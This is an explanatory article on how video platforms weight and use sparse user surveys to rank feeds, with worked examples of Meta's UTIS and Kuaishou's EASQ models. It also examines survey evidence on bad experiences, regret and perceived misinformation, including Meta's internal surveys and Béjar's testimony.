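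Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 10% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 2% answer, and 50% of those are satisfied.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Satisfied answers | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 | – |
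| Answers after weighting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied answers after weighting | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |

The raw figure is 90 out of 120, or 75%. It is too high because heavy users gave five-sixths of the answers but make up half of the people asked. To correct this, the platform can weight each answer by the inverse of the response rate in that user's group, the same method used for viewings of rarely shown videos. This gives 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017), which used this method in a survey of readers, explains that people who are unlikely to answer get more weight because each represents a larger number of similar people.

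Real platforms use many characteristics instead of two groups. TikTok trains a model to predict whether each person will submit a survey, and one of the most useful inputs is how many surveys they have submitted before. Meta used age, region, activity and how long people had been on the platform. Its researchers then checked that the weighted respondents closely resembled the wider group on each characteristic.

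Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people. In the example, if one light user had answered "satisfied" instead of "dissatisfied", the weighted figure would have risen by 2.5 percentage points. The same change from one heavy user would have raised it by only 0.5. Engineers often limit the largest weights for this reason. A cap of 30 would make the figure about 69%, which is steadier but still partly biased towards heavy users. Christakopoulou and colleagues accepted a similar compromise. In a live test, rankings based on their weighted model reduced signs of dissatisfaction, with larger gains among people who rarely answered surveys.

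### What weighting cannot repair

The 65% figure assumes that people in each group who did not answer would have answered like those who did. The survey can't confirm this, because 1,880 of the 2,000 people did not answer. The true figure could be anywhere from 4.5%, if all of them were dissatisfied, to 98.5%, if all of them were satisfied.

More realistically, satisfied light users may be more willing to answer than dissatisfied ones. If only 30% of all light users were satisfied, and the figure for heavy users were correct, the true share of satisfied users overall would be 55%. Weighting would still give 65%, because it uses the same 20 light users' answers.

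There is evidence that satisfaction affects who replies. Christakopoulou and colleagues found higher response rates where ratings were higher. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to estimate from chat logs how customers of a chat service would have rated it, and concluded that most of those who gave no rating were probably dissatisfied. These are predictions, and customer service differs from a video feed, but they suggest that people who don't reply aren't necessarily satisfied. Weighting replies by characteristics such as age or activity can correct for this only as far as those characteristics explain the difference in satisfaction between users who reply and those who don't.

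It also can't supply answers from people who never respond, or answers about skipped videos that the survey left out. And it doesn't correct for a misleading question or an answer that someone gave to look good.

Randomly assigning people to groups in an A/B test doesn't remove non-response bias either, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out, because people in both groups can still choose whether to answer. Suppose 60 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied people answer in the group with the old feed, which gives 60% satisfaction. The new feed changes nobody's opinion, but it annoys half of the dissatisfied people so much that they close the survey. Satisfaction then appears to rise to 75%, because 60 of the 80 remaining answers are from satisfied people. Engineers should therefore compare response rates between the groups before believing a rise in satisfaction.

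## Training a ranking model on few survey answers

To use survey answers in a feed, a platform has to estimate from very few responses what each user would say about the videos it didn't ask them about.

### One answer in 10,000 views

Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of the questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. At that rate, someone who watched 90 videos a day would answer less than once every 111 days, while the app would record about 10,000 viewing times.

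Survey answers would have almost no effect on a ranking model trained in the ordinary way on both survey answers and viewing times. During training, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the software measures the errors and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the total error. If the batch contains 10,000 viewing times and one survey answer, the viewing times determine nearly all of the adjustment. The software won't make a change that improves the prediction of the answer but slightly worsens the predictions of viewing time.

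Engineers could count each survey answer 10,000 times to make up for how few there are, but then one mistaken tap would change the model as much as 10,000 views. Li and colleagues warn that adjusting the main model directly with so few answers can make it unstable, especially when it updates continuously, as Kuaishou's does. Training a separate model only on the answers would leave the main one unchanged. But Christakopoulou and colleagues point out that a model with many parameters can overfit such sparse data, learning chance patterns in the sample instead of patterns that hold for other users. A model with few parameters would still have to learn from scratch what users and videos are like.

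Deployed systems mostly learn about users and videos from behaviour. They use survey answers for the smaller task of learning how that information relates to satisfaction.

### Early attempts at YouTube and Kuaishou

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a YouTube ranking model that was optimised for several competing objectives at once. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these included satisfaction as measured by surveys. The model used a shared set of small networks to make its different predictions. By 2021, YouTube was using the survey answers it received to predict how all of its viewers would answer.

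*SAQRec*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, describes a two-stage method that Kuaishou tested. The first stage trains a satisfaction model on the available survey answers, correcting for who gets surveyed and who responds. That model then estimates an answer for every view that has none. In the second stage, the main model learns to predict both clicks and these estimated answers, which engineers call pseudo-labels. Every view now has a satisfaction label, so click data no longer far outnumbers satisfaction data. But pseudo-labels don't add information, and any mistake in the satisfaction model gets copied into millions of them.

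The offline tests measured how well the method picked out the next video a user clicked from among 99 others. It put the right video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best alternative. In a seven-day test on 10% of Kuaishou's traffic, watch time per user rose by 0.124%, and the ratio of positive reactions, such as likes and shares, to negative ones rose by 0.333%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater satisfaction. But both tests used clicks, watch time and reactions to judge how well the method learned satisfaction, and these are the kinds of behaviour that the surveys were meant to correct for.

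### Meta adds a small layer

Meta's model for Facebook Reels, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, works as follows:

1. Each day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day.
2. Engineers reduce each answer to yes or no, which removes some of the random variation in how people use the scale.
3. The main ranking model, which has learned from a huge number of views, makes its usual predictions about how the viewer will react to the video.
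4. A small additional model, or layer, takes those predictions as inputs, along with some facts about the user and the video, and estimates the probability of a yes.

The layer can be small because the main model has already done most of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses only three of the main model's predictions and has learned this formula:

log-odds of a yes = −1.33 + (chance of finishing) + 30 × (chance of a like) − 24 × (chance of "Not interested")

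In the earlier ranking example, video A had a 60% chance of being finished, a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of "Not interested". Its log-odds are −1.33 + 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance of a yes. Video B, with chances of 35%, 5% and 0.5%, has log-odds of −1.33 + 0.35 + 1.50 − 0.12 = 0.40, or a 60% chance of a yes. The layer had to learn only four numbers, and a few thousand answers are enough for that.

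A layer this simple would only be another way of weighting behaviour. It would give the same estimate to any two videos with the same three predictions, even if users loved one and resented the other. Meta's layer also uses facts about content and interests, which give it some chance of telling them apart. Instagram's Reels feed also predicts a survey answer, whether the user would press "Interested" if asked. Meta lists only behavioural signals for this prediction, such as likes, saved videos and the authors whose reels the user left within three seconds. A predicted answer is therefore still an inference from what people do, although the model was trained on real answers.

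In the final stage of ranking, the output of UTIS is one more term in the formula, so videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost and those with a low one move down. This stage can only reorder the videos it receives, so it matters that UTIS also helps choose them earlier. Meta uses its estimates to re-rank the list of each user's interests, and as training targets for the faster models that search for videos.

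### Reading Meta's results

Meta compared the precision, recall and accuracy of UTIS with those of an earlier rule for guessing users' interests. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users agreed were matches. Recall is the share of actual matches that the model predicted, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. Meta's percentages imply that users gave a positive answer for about 39% of the videos, which is enough to estimate the counts behind the percentages.

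| Out of 1,000 surveyed videos | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted matches that users confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Matches that the prediction missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The earlier rule was a weak baseline. Always predicting "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, which is more often than the rule was. UTIS is about 11 percentage points more accurate than that prediction.

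Precision rose by 15 points and accuracy by 12, but some press accounts confuse the two measures. Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. This compares the old precision with the new accuracy, which makes the gain look like about 23 points.

Meta also ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the changes are relative, a feed that used to get 40 high ratings out of 100 would now get about 42. Meta reports that retention improved too, but doesn't say by how much in its announcement.

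### Kuaishou builds a separate path

In January 2026, Li and colleagues described EASQ, a system that Kuaishou has deployed. They wanted the ranking model to learn from new survey answers as they arrive. The two-stage method could not do this because it trained its satisfaction model in advance. EASQ gives the answers their own parameters inside the main model, so training on behaviour can't overwrite what the model has learned from the answers.

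A ranking model stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called parameters. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, far too many to adjust using a few survey answers. A low-rank adapter is a small correction to the main model's parameters, built by multiplying two thin tables, for example one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. The result is the same size as the original table but depends on only 16,000 numbers.

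During training, errors in predicting survey answers change the adapter but not the main model's tables. The part of the model that predicts behaviour can use the adapter's output, but its errors don't change the adapter. Engineers call this barrier a stop-gradient, because it stops errors on one side from changing the parameters on the other.

Next come two groups of small networks, called experts, one for behaviour and one for satisfaction. The satisfaction experts learn from pairs of videos, one that got a better answer than the other. For each pair, training penalises them with this loss, which is smaller when they give the better video a higher score:

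satisfaction loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the satisfaction score of the better video and s₋ is the score of the other. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At this point the model can predict satisfaction, but Kuaishou ranks videos by the main score, which still mostly reflects behaviour. A third loss brings the main score closer to the answers. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two replies:

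alignment loss = −log σ(β × [log(m₊/s₊) − log(m₋/s₋)])

Here m₊ and m₋ are the main model's scores for the better and worse videos, and β is a constant that Kuaishou sets to 0.1. The loss gets smaller as the main model scores the better video higher relative to the worse one. Suppose a user was satisfied with video B and dissatisfied with video A. If the satisfaction experts score B at 0.6 and A at 0.3, but the main model scores B at 0.4 and A at 0.5, the loss is 0.740. If training changes the main model's scores to 0.5 for B and 0.4 for A, the loss falls to 0.717. Training pushes the main model to change more strongly when the satisfaction experts separate the two videos more clearly than the main model does.

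For language models, the scores used in place of s come from a frozen copy of an earlier model, which stops the new one from changing too much. Li and colleagues replaced the copy with the satisfaction experts because a frozen copy would soon be out of date on a feed whose model is trained continuously. EASQ keeps the main model stable mostly by continuing to train it on behaviour.

The full training objective adds the three losses:

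total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the survey answers count. Raising λ₂ improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model learning less from behaviour.

After training, Kuaishou orders the feed by the main score alone. The surveys affect that score through the model's training, so an auditor would not find a separate satisfaction term in it. Meta's approach is easier to inspect and reverse because the predicted survey answer is a separate term in its ranking formula.

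### Kuaishou's results

Li and colleagues tested EASQ offline in two settings in the app, using videos that users had rated in the questionnaire. The table shows how often each method put a satisfying video first.

| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers added as ordinary training data | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| SAQRec | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| EASQ | 47.7% | 51.1% |

The gap between the first and last rows supports the idea that survey answers need their own path. The lead over SAQRec in the first setting is less convincing. All the hit rates reported there for the first two methods, including those for the top five and top ten places, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the comparison may have used very few lists. If so, a single list could account for the difference.

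When the researchers removed parts of EASQ one at a time, performance fell most without the adapter. They did not test a version that learned from the answers less often, so it is unclear how much the continuous updates contribute. Because each user rarely answers surveys, most of the benefit of fresh answers would have to come from other people's opinions of the same or similar videos.

The online test ran for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic.

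| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The survey answers improved in both settings, but this was partly expected, because Kuaishou judged the model by the same question it had used to train it. A different question would be a more independent test. Watch time also rose, so the test doesn't show whether the company would have chosen satisfaction or viewing if the two had conflicted.

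Li and colleagues also compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour. People who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged less than usual with the video, and those who answered "Satisfied" had engaged more. The researchers take this as evidence that the answers are valid. The pattern makes it less likely that people were tapping at random, but if answers always matched behaviour, the questionnaire would be unnecessary. It is useful because people sometimes watch a video for a long time and then say they disliked it.

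### The two videos again

The table adds predicted satisfaction, with a weight of 1, to the two videos' scores under the first set of weights in the earlier example.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from behaviour | 0.59 | 0.395 |
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| New score | 0.89 | 0.995 |

B now ranks first, although none of the predictions about behaviour have changed. If the weight on satisfaction were below 0.65, A would still lead.

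The result also depends on the prediction being right. If B's true chance of satisfying the user was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.60, its score should have been 0.845 and A should have stayed ahead.

### How accurate the predictions are

According to Cunningham and colleagues, one platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, though it could do better in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

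Predictions this weak should rarely be as far apart as 0.3 and 0.6. If half of all answers are positive, the predictions are right on average, and their correlation with the answers is 0.2, about two-thirds of the predictions would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A more typical pair would be 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and the survey term would then need a weight of almost 2 to put B first.

Weak predictions can still be useful. A single survey answer depends on the viewer's mood and many other things that no model could have data on, so even a very good model would often be wrong about one person. But if 45% of viewers are satisfied with one video and 55% with another, showing 1,000 people the second instead of the first would satisfy about 100 more of them.

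Newer models may be more accurate. The counts estimated from Meta's results imply a correlation of about 0.4 for UTIS, compared with 0.14 for the earlier rule. These figures are only roughly comparable with the workshop's, because Meta asked about interests and reduced both the answers and the predictions to yes or no. Several companies at the workshop found that the same model worked better for some users than for others, and that its accuracy varied between topics such as cats and politics. They thought they might need to collect extra answers where it did badly.

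### Satisfied people and satisfying videos

A model can predict survey answers well and still be little use for ranking. If it learned only that some people rate generously and others complain, its predictions would often be right, but they would be the same for every video in a person's feed. Ranking requires predicting which of two videos the same person would prefer.

TikTok adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score. Few users answer surveys about several videos, so Yu and colleagues couldn't directly test how well the model compared videos for one person. Instead, they used likes, shares and favourites as substitutes for satisfaction, and reports and dislikes as substitutes for a complaint that a video was inappropriate.

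The table shows how often the best version of the model gave the higher score to the right one of two examples. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Survey | Across all users, survey answers | Within one user's videos, substitute actions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.772 | 0.717 |
| Inappropriate content | 0.806 | 0.705 |
| Sexual content | 0.797 | 0.681 |

The two columns use different evidence, which may explain part of the gap. But we would also expect lower scores within one user's videos if the model partly predicts which users complain. The three inputs the researchers found most important were language, region and device, which describe the user's circumstances more than the video. They can still help with ranking when combined with facts about the video, for example if people in one region object to a joke that is popular in another.

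After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The falls in reports and dislikes are stronger evidence, because TikTok had not trained the model on those actions. In a separate long-term experiment, improvements to the model's design raised retention by 0.01%. The survey model therefore seems to have removed some unwelcome videos, with little effect on whether people came back.

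### A better clip and a longer evening

All these experiments come from the companies that built the systems, and companies are more likely to publish changes that worked. Still, the results from Meta, Kuaishou and TikTok agree, which makes it plausible that using predicted survey answers improves users' ratings of single videos. It is harder to judge whether users are happier with the time they spend, because all three systems learn from questions about individual videos.

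If the feed had used predicted satisfaction during the woman's hour of clips, it might have replaced the celebrity quarrel with a better comedian. She would probably have been more satisfied with each clip, and she might have stayed until half past twelve. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the feed could have chosen videos of higher value and also made the session harder to stop. Meta and Kuaishou both reported more engagement along with better survey answers, which could mean that people found more worth watching or that they had more trouble leaving.

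Surveys about the whole experience could help separate these, but they rarely detect the effect of a change in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a 2018 holdout test found only 0.5% more people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Detecting the effect of one new term in the score on such a survey would probably take an enormous test. A platform could still run one by withholding the survey term from one group of users for several months and asking users in both groups in the morning whether they had spent the previous evening as they wanted.

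## Measuring regret, perceived misinformation and other bad experiences

Many bad experiences, such as regret about a whole evening, leave no trace in the log or a misleading one. If a teenager watches fitness clips for twenty minutes and ends up feeling worse about her body, the app records twenty minutes of interest in fitness. Platforms and outside researchers learn about such experiences by asking people what happened to them over the past week or month.

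### Meta's weekly measure

Meta ran a continuous survey on Facebook and Instagram called the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). "Integrity problems" is the company's term for things such as bullying, nudity, fake accounts and misleading posts. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019, gave the US Senate annotated copies of Meta's internal pages in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023).

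For each problem, Meta estimated the share of people who had encountered it in the last seven days, the share who had heard about it from friends or the news, and how bad it was for those affected. On one dashboard from February 2021, the estimated share who had encountered the problem was about 11% for nudity and 22% for misleading political content.

People could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Meta reported only the first answer but offered the second to reduce over-reporting. Without the second option, someone who had a bad experience two weeks ago might say it happened in the last 7 days, because they want to report it and could otherwise only answer "No".

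Asking people how bad an experience was can also show changes that a count would miss. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which recent changes to Instagram made the bullying that people reported less severe, but no less common.

### Instagram's survey of 22 problems

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran a more detailed survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). Almost 240,000 users took part, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Instagram's internal slides (2024) list 22 questions, including whether people had received unwanted sexual advances, felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, or felt they lacked control over what they saw.

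Instagram asked each person about five of the 22 problems, chosen at random, and offered the same three answers as TRIPS. People who reported a problem then said where in the app it happened, how often, how it made them feel and what they did about it.

In total, 51.6% reported at least one of their five problems in the past week. Béjar told Mark Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience", but the 22 problems included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash, which few people would call harmful. The share who had met at least one of the 22 was also probably higher, because each person answered only five questions. For both reasons, the rates for single problems are more informative than the total.

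The follow-up answers help separate problems that ranking could reduce from those it could not. People said that 69% of unwanted advances came through direct messages, which a feed's ranking doesn't control. They said they saw 32% of the self-harm content in the main feed or in Stories. The order of the problems also changes when frequency is counted. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th by the share of people who reported it, but 7th when Instagram multiplied that share by how often they saw such posts.

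Instagram also surveyed a holdout group that had not received changes made in the first half of 2021. People who had received the changes were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing images or difficulty posting, but more likely to report worries about privacy.

Some widely repeated figures for teenagers were almost twice as high as they should have been. In October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg the percentages in the middle column below, which he had received from company researchers. They covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. Since 54.1% of that age group had done so, multiplying the percentages by 0.541 gives approximate figures for the whole group.

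| Users aged 13 to 15, past seven days | Figure in the email | Approximate share of all users that age |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bullied them | 21.8% | 12% |
| They felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| They received unwanted advances | 24.4% | 13% |

The corrected figures fit Instagram's separate results for girls and boys. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys felt worse about themselves, which averages 21%. Béjar pointed out the error himself in his notes for the Senate. The corrected figures still show that about one in eight users that age reported an unwanted advance within a single week. They leave out the third of respondents who stopped before the last question, which asked their age.

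### How the results became public

Meta did not publish these surveys. Some TRIPS documents became public in 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen leaked thousands of internal files. Béjar testified to a Senate panel in November 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported. The BEEF slides became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta.

In February 2026, a filing in a federal case in California revealed that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had told Meta they saw unwanted nudity on Instagram. In testimony included in the filing, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that the company does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" (Claims Journal, 2026).

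Béjar testified again in August 2026, when a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland. He said the company's culture had put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). A week later, Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg never took the stand (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The trial therefore ended without a verdict on what Meta's surveys had shown.

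Mosseri's criticism is partly valid for single percentages, because people misremember dates and disagree about what counts as bullying. It is weaker for comparisons with a holdout group, because people in both groups make the same kinds of mistake. A difference between the groups is therefore more likely to come from the product.

### Surveys by outsiders

The USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) asks Americans about many platforms at once, which no company can easily do. The first wave had 1,965 respondents, and later waves returned to the same research panel, which the center uses to get a nationally representative sample. The survey asks each platform's users whether, in the past 28 days, they experienced something there that affected them negatively, saw content they consider bad for the world, felt a meaningful connection with others, or learned something useful.

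Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports the results up to January 2025. X had the highest share of users who had seen something bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. No platform's share had changed significantly since early 2023. TikTok's had fallen most, by 3.1 percentage points, but that was within the margin of error. On YouTube, 51% of users had learned something useful.

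These figures aren't directly comparable with Instagram's, because the Neely Center asks about four weeks and Instagram asked about one. When 10% of users have a bad experience each week, the four-week figure is still 10% if the same people are affected every time, but 34% if a random 10% are affected each week.

The survey also stops covering people once they quit. X lost more than a quarter of its US adult users over the period. If those who disliked it most were the first to leave, the experiences of the remaining users would look better even if X had changed nothing.

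*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on Instagram's results for teenagers. It reports a 2025 survey of a representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17. In the previous four weeks, 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages. The gap between girls and boys is close to the one Instagram found, although the questions covered different periods and platforms, and the small sample leaves a margin of error of several percentage points. Unwanted sexual images had reached 13.5% of the teenagers online, compared with 2.0% offline.

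Other outside surveys can't show how common an experience is. Three campaign groups surveyed 7,000 users of Meta's platforms in 2025, after the company relaxed its rules on hate speech. Most respondents were women or LGBTQ people, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025). The groups recruited them through their own emails and social media, which GLAAD says was meant to reach the communities most at risk. One in six respondents said they had been the victim of gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms. This is good evidence that such violence happens there, but people who had experienced it had more reason to respond.

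In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that the share of rule-breaking content had stayed largely unchanged for most types of problem. But Meta had just changed its rules, so users could have seen more posts they find hateful even if that share stayed the same. A better test would be to ask random samples of users the same question before and after the change.

Even a random sample can mislead if readers don't see the answer scale. Verasight's *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative* reports that 50% of 1,000 US adults called at least half of their feed negative or distressing in early 2025. That includes the 20% who chose the middle of a seven-point scale, which people often do when they are unsure. 29% chose a point above the middle.

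### Regret about a video

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret to test whether a platform serves people's long-term preferences. Anyone running such a survey has to decide whether to ask about regret over a video, a session or a habit, because people's answers may differ for each.

The largest public attempt to collect reports of regret about individual videos is RegretsReporter, a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Volunteers pressed a button when they regretted watching a YouTube video. In 2021 Mozilla published an analysis of 3,362 reports from 1,662 volunteers in 91 countries. Misinformation was the most common category, and others included graphic violence, hate speech and scams. Mozilla later used the extension to test YouTube's feedback buttons.

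YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70% of all viewing, so this figure doesn't show that recommended videos were more likely to be regretted. Mozilla had stronger evidence that they were, because its volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a video YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for.

Fewer than one in twenty of the more than 37,000 people who installed the extension filed a report. The volunteers had chosen to help an organisation that publicly criticised YouTube's recommendations, and the button probably made them think of shocking videos more than dull ones. The reports therefore can't show how often ordinary viewers regret what they watch. Comparing recommended videos with ones the volunteers searched for is fairer, since the same people judged both, though people also have a better idea of what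 to expect when they search. The extension also didn't cover the phone app, and most of the reports date from before YouTube launched Shorts worldwide.

### Regret about a session

The better evidence on short video measures regret after each session. Ahmed and colleagues used a phone app to send 21 participants a short survey whenever they closed a social media app. Regret averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the variation was between sessions by the same person and 20% was between people, so a platform that labelled some users as regretful and others as content would miss most of the variation.

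Regret was 0.3 points higher after sessions between midnight and ten in the morning, even after accounting for their length. It also seemed higher when people had come from a work app, but that result could be due to chance.

A model could partly predict regret before a session began, using the time of day, recent screen time and similar facts. Given two sessions by the same person, one of which they regretted more than usual, it picked the more regretted one about 73% of the time. Adding heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch raised this only to 74%.

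Regret followed overstaying more closely than session length, but participants reported their regret and how far they had overstayed in the same survey, so annoyance could have affected both answers. Other research supports the finding, though. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of 86,402 sessions of app use in which whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic a session felt, while its length did not.

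The same review describes a study by Cho and colleagues in which people rarely regretted sending messages or posting, but often regretted scrolling through feeds and following recommendations. Guo and colleagues analysed more than 34,000 screenshots and found that regret was highest when people drifted away from what they had opened the phone to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions. Recommendations that distracted people from their original purpose were among the conditions that raised regret. Both results suggest asking users what they came to do, as well as how they felt afterwards.

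### Regret about a habit

Someone can be content with most of their evenings on an app and still wish they had never started using it. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. Addiction differs from regret, since Frankfurt's willing addict would score high on addiction and low on regret, but an addiction measure does at least cover the whole habit.

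In a poll reported by MediaPost, Gen Z adults said which technologies they wished had never been invented. The table shows their answers alongside the regret that Ahmed and colleagues recorded after sessions.

| App | Average regret after a session, from 1 to 7 | Gen Z adults who wish nobody had invented it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 3.80 | 15% |
| TikTok | 3.61 | 47% |
| X | 2.53 | 50% |

YouTube ranks worst on one measure and best on the other. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the session figures come from 21 people who seldom used TikTok or X. The questions also cover different things. A person might often stay too long on YouTube and still value having it for learning to cook. They might spend only a few minutes at a time on X and think it has made politics worse for everyone. Auditors could rank the three apps in nearly opposite orders depending on which question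 they used.

Surveys can also ask whether an app caused a particular harm. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of teenage TikTok users said the app had disrupted their sleep in the past four weeks. The figures were 28% for Instagram and 11% for text messaging. The teenagers were judging the cause themselves, and some may have opened TikTok because they already couldn't sleep. Still, a designer can learn more about what to change from these answers than from a general wish that TikTok did not exist.

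### What users call false

Instagram also asked whether people had seen anything "false or misleading". Users are the best authority on most problems in the survey, such as whether a picture bothered them. But a user who calls a post false may be wrong, and users won't report false posts that they believe.

People are fairly good at telling true news from false under test conditions. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 papers, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true headlines 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones, a large gap. They were better at recognising false headlines as false than true ones as true.

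That tendency to doubt matters a great deal on a real feed, because most posts are not false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are false, and users doubt 70% of the false posts and 20% of the true ones. They will doubt 35 false posts and 190 true ones, so only 16% of the posts they doubt are false. If the platform then removed all 50 false posts, a survey of perceived misinformation would show only a small improvement, with the share of posts that users doubted falling from 22.5% to 20%.

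Politics makes users' judgements less reliable still. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of headlines that went against their own side, by 0.78 standard deviations, but no worse at telling which of those headlines were true. Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that contributors to Birdwatch, Twitter's system for letting users add notes to misleading posts, were more likely to call a post misleading if its author was a political opponent. Seeing a false headline just once also makes people more likely to believe it later, as Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed in 2018, so a claim that a feed repeats may draw fewer complaints as it spreads.

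Groups can judge the accuracy of news better than individuals. In 2021 Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles, and asked 1,128 ordinary Americans to judge them from the headline and first sentence. All three fact-checkers agreed on only about half of the articles. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as those ratings matched one another. But the same year, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues tested crowds on popular articles soon after publication and found that they did worse than professionals.

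A feed rarely shows a post to a balanced audience, since a false claim about one party mostly reaches people inclined to believe it. A platform that wants to use its users' judgement of what is true therefore has to choose a mixed group of raters instead of counting the reactions of whoever saw the post.

The age groups that report the most misinformation may not be the ones that see the most. On Instagram, the share of users who reported false or misleading content differed by up to 17.5 percentage points between age groups and was highest among people under 27. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that older people may see more misinformation in their feeds. Younger people may report more because they use Instagram more or notice falsehoods more readily. A platform that used these reports to direct its fact-checking could therefore focus on the wrong users' feeds.

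People's beliefs about others are even less reliable. Dada's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* describes a study in which participants guessed that 43% of Reddit's users had posted severely toxic comments, while the true figure was about 3%.

Perceived misinformation is still worth measuring as an experience. People who think their feed is full of lies may stop trusting accurate posts too, and a drop in the number of posts that fact-checkers rate false won't reassure them if they don't notice it. But to find out whether a feed spreads false claims about vaccines, a platform needs experts to check a random sample of the posts it showed.

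### What classifiers and complaints miss

Platforms usually track harm by counting user reports and by running classifiers, which are models that detect rule-breaking posts. Both methods miss many of the bad experiences people describe in surveys.

Béjar told Zuckerberg that 1% of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases. Some of the other 99% had nothing to report, since a crash or too many adverts breaks no rule. But people who did see unpleasant content more often blocked or muted the account, or closed the app, than reported it, so a platform that counts only reports will miss them.

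Classifiers that detect rule violations miss bad experiences that the rules don't cover. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted a video about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking Instagram's rules. In data that Facebook gathered in 2018, users rated posts that came close to breaking the rules just as harmful as posts that broke them. Researchers working with Mozilla reviewed videos that its volunteers regretted and judged that only 12% broke YouTube's rules or came close enough that YouTube should not have recommended them.

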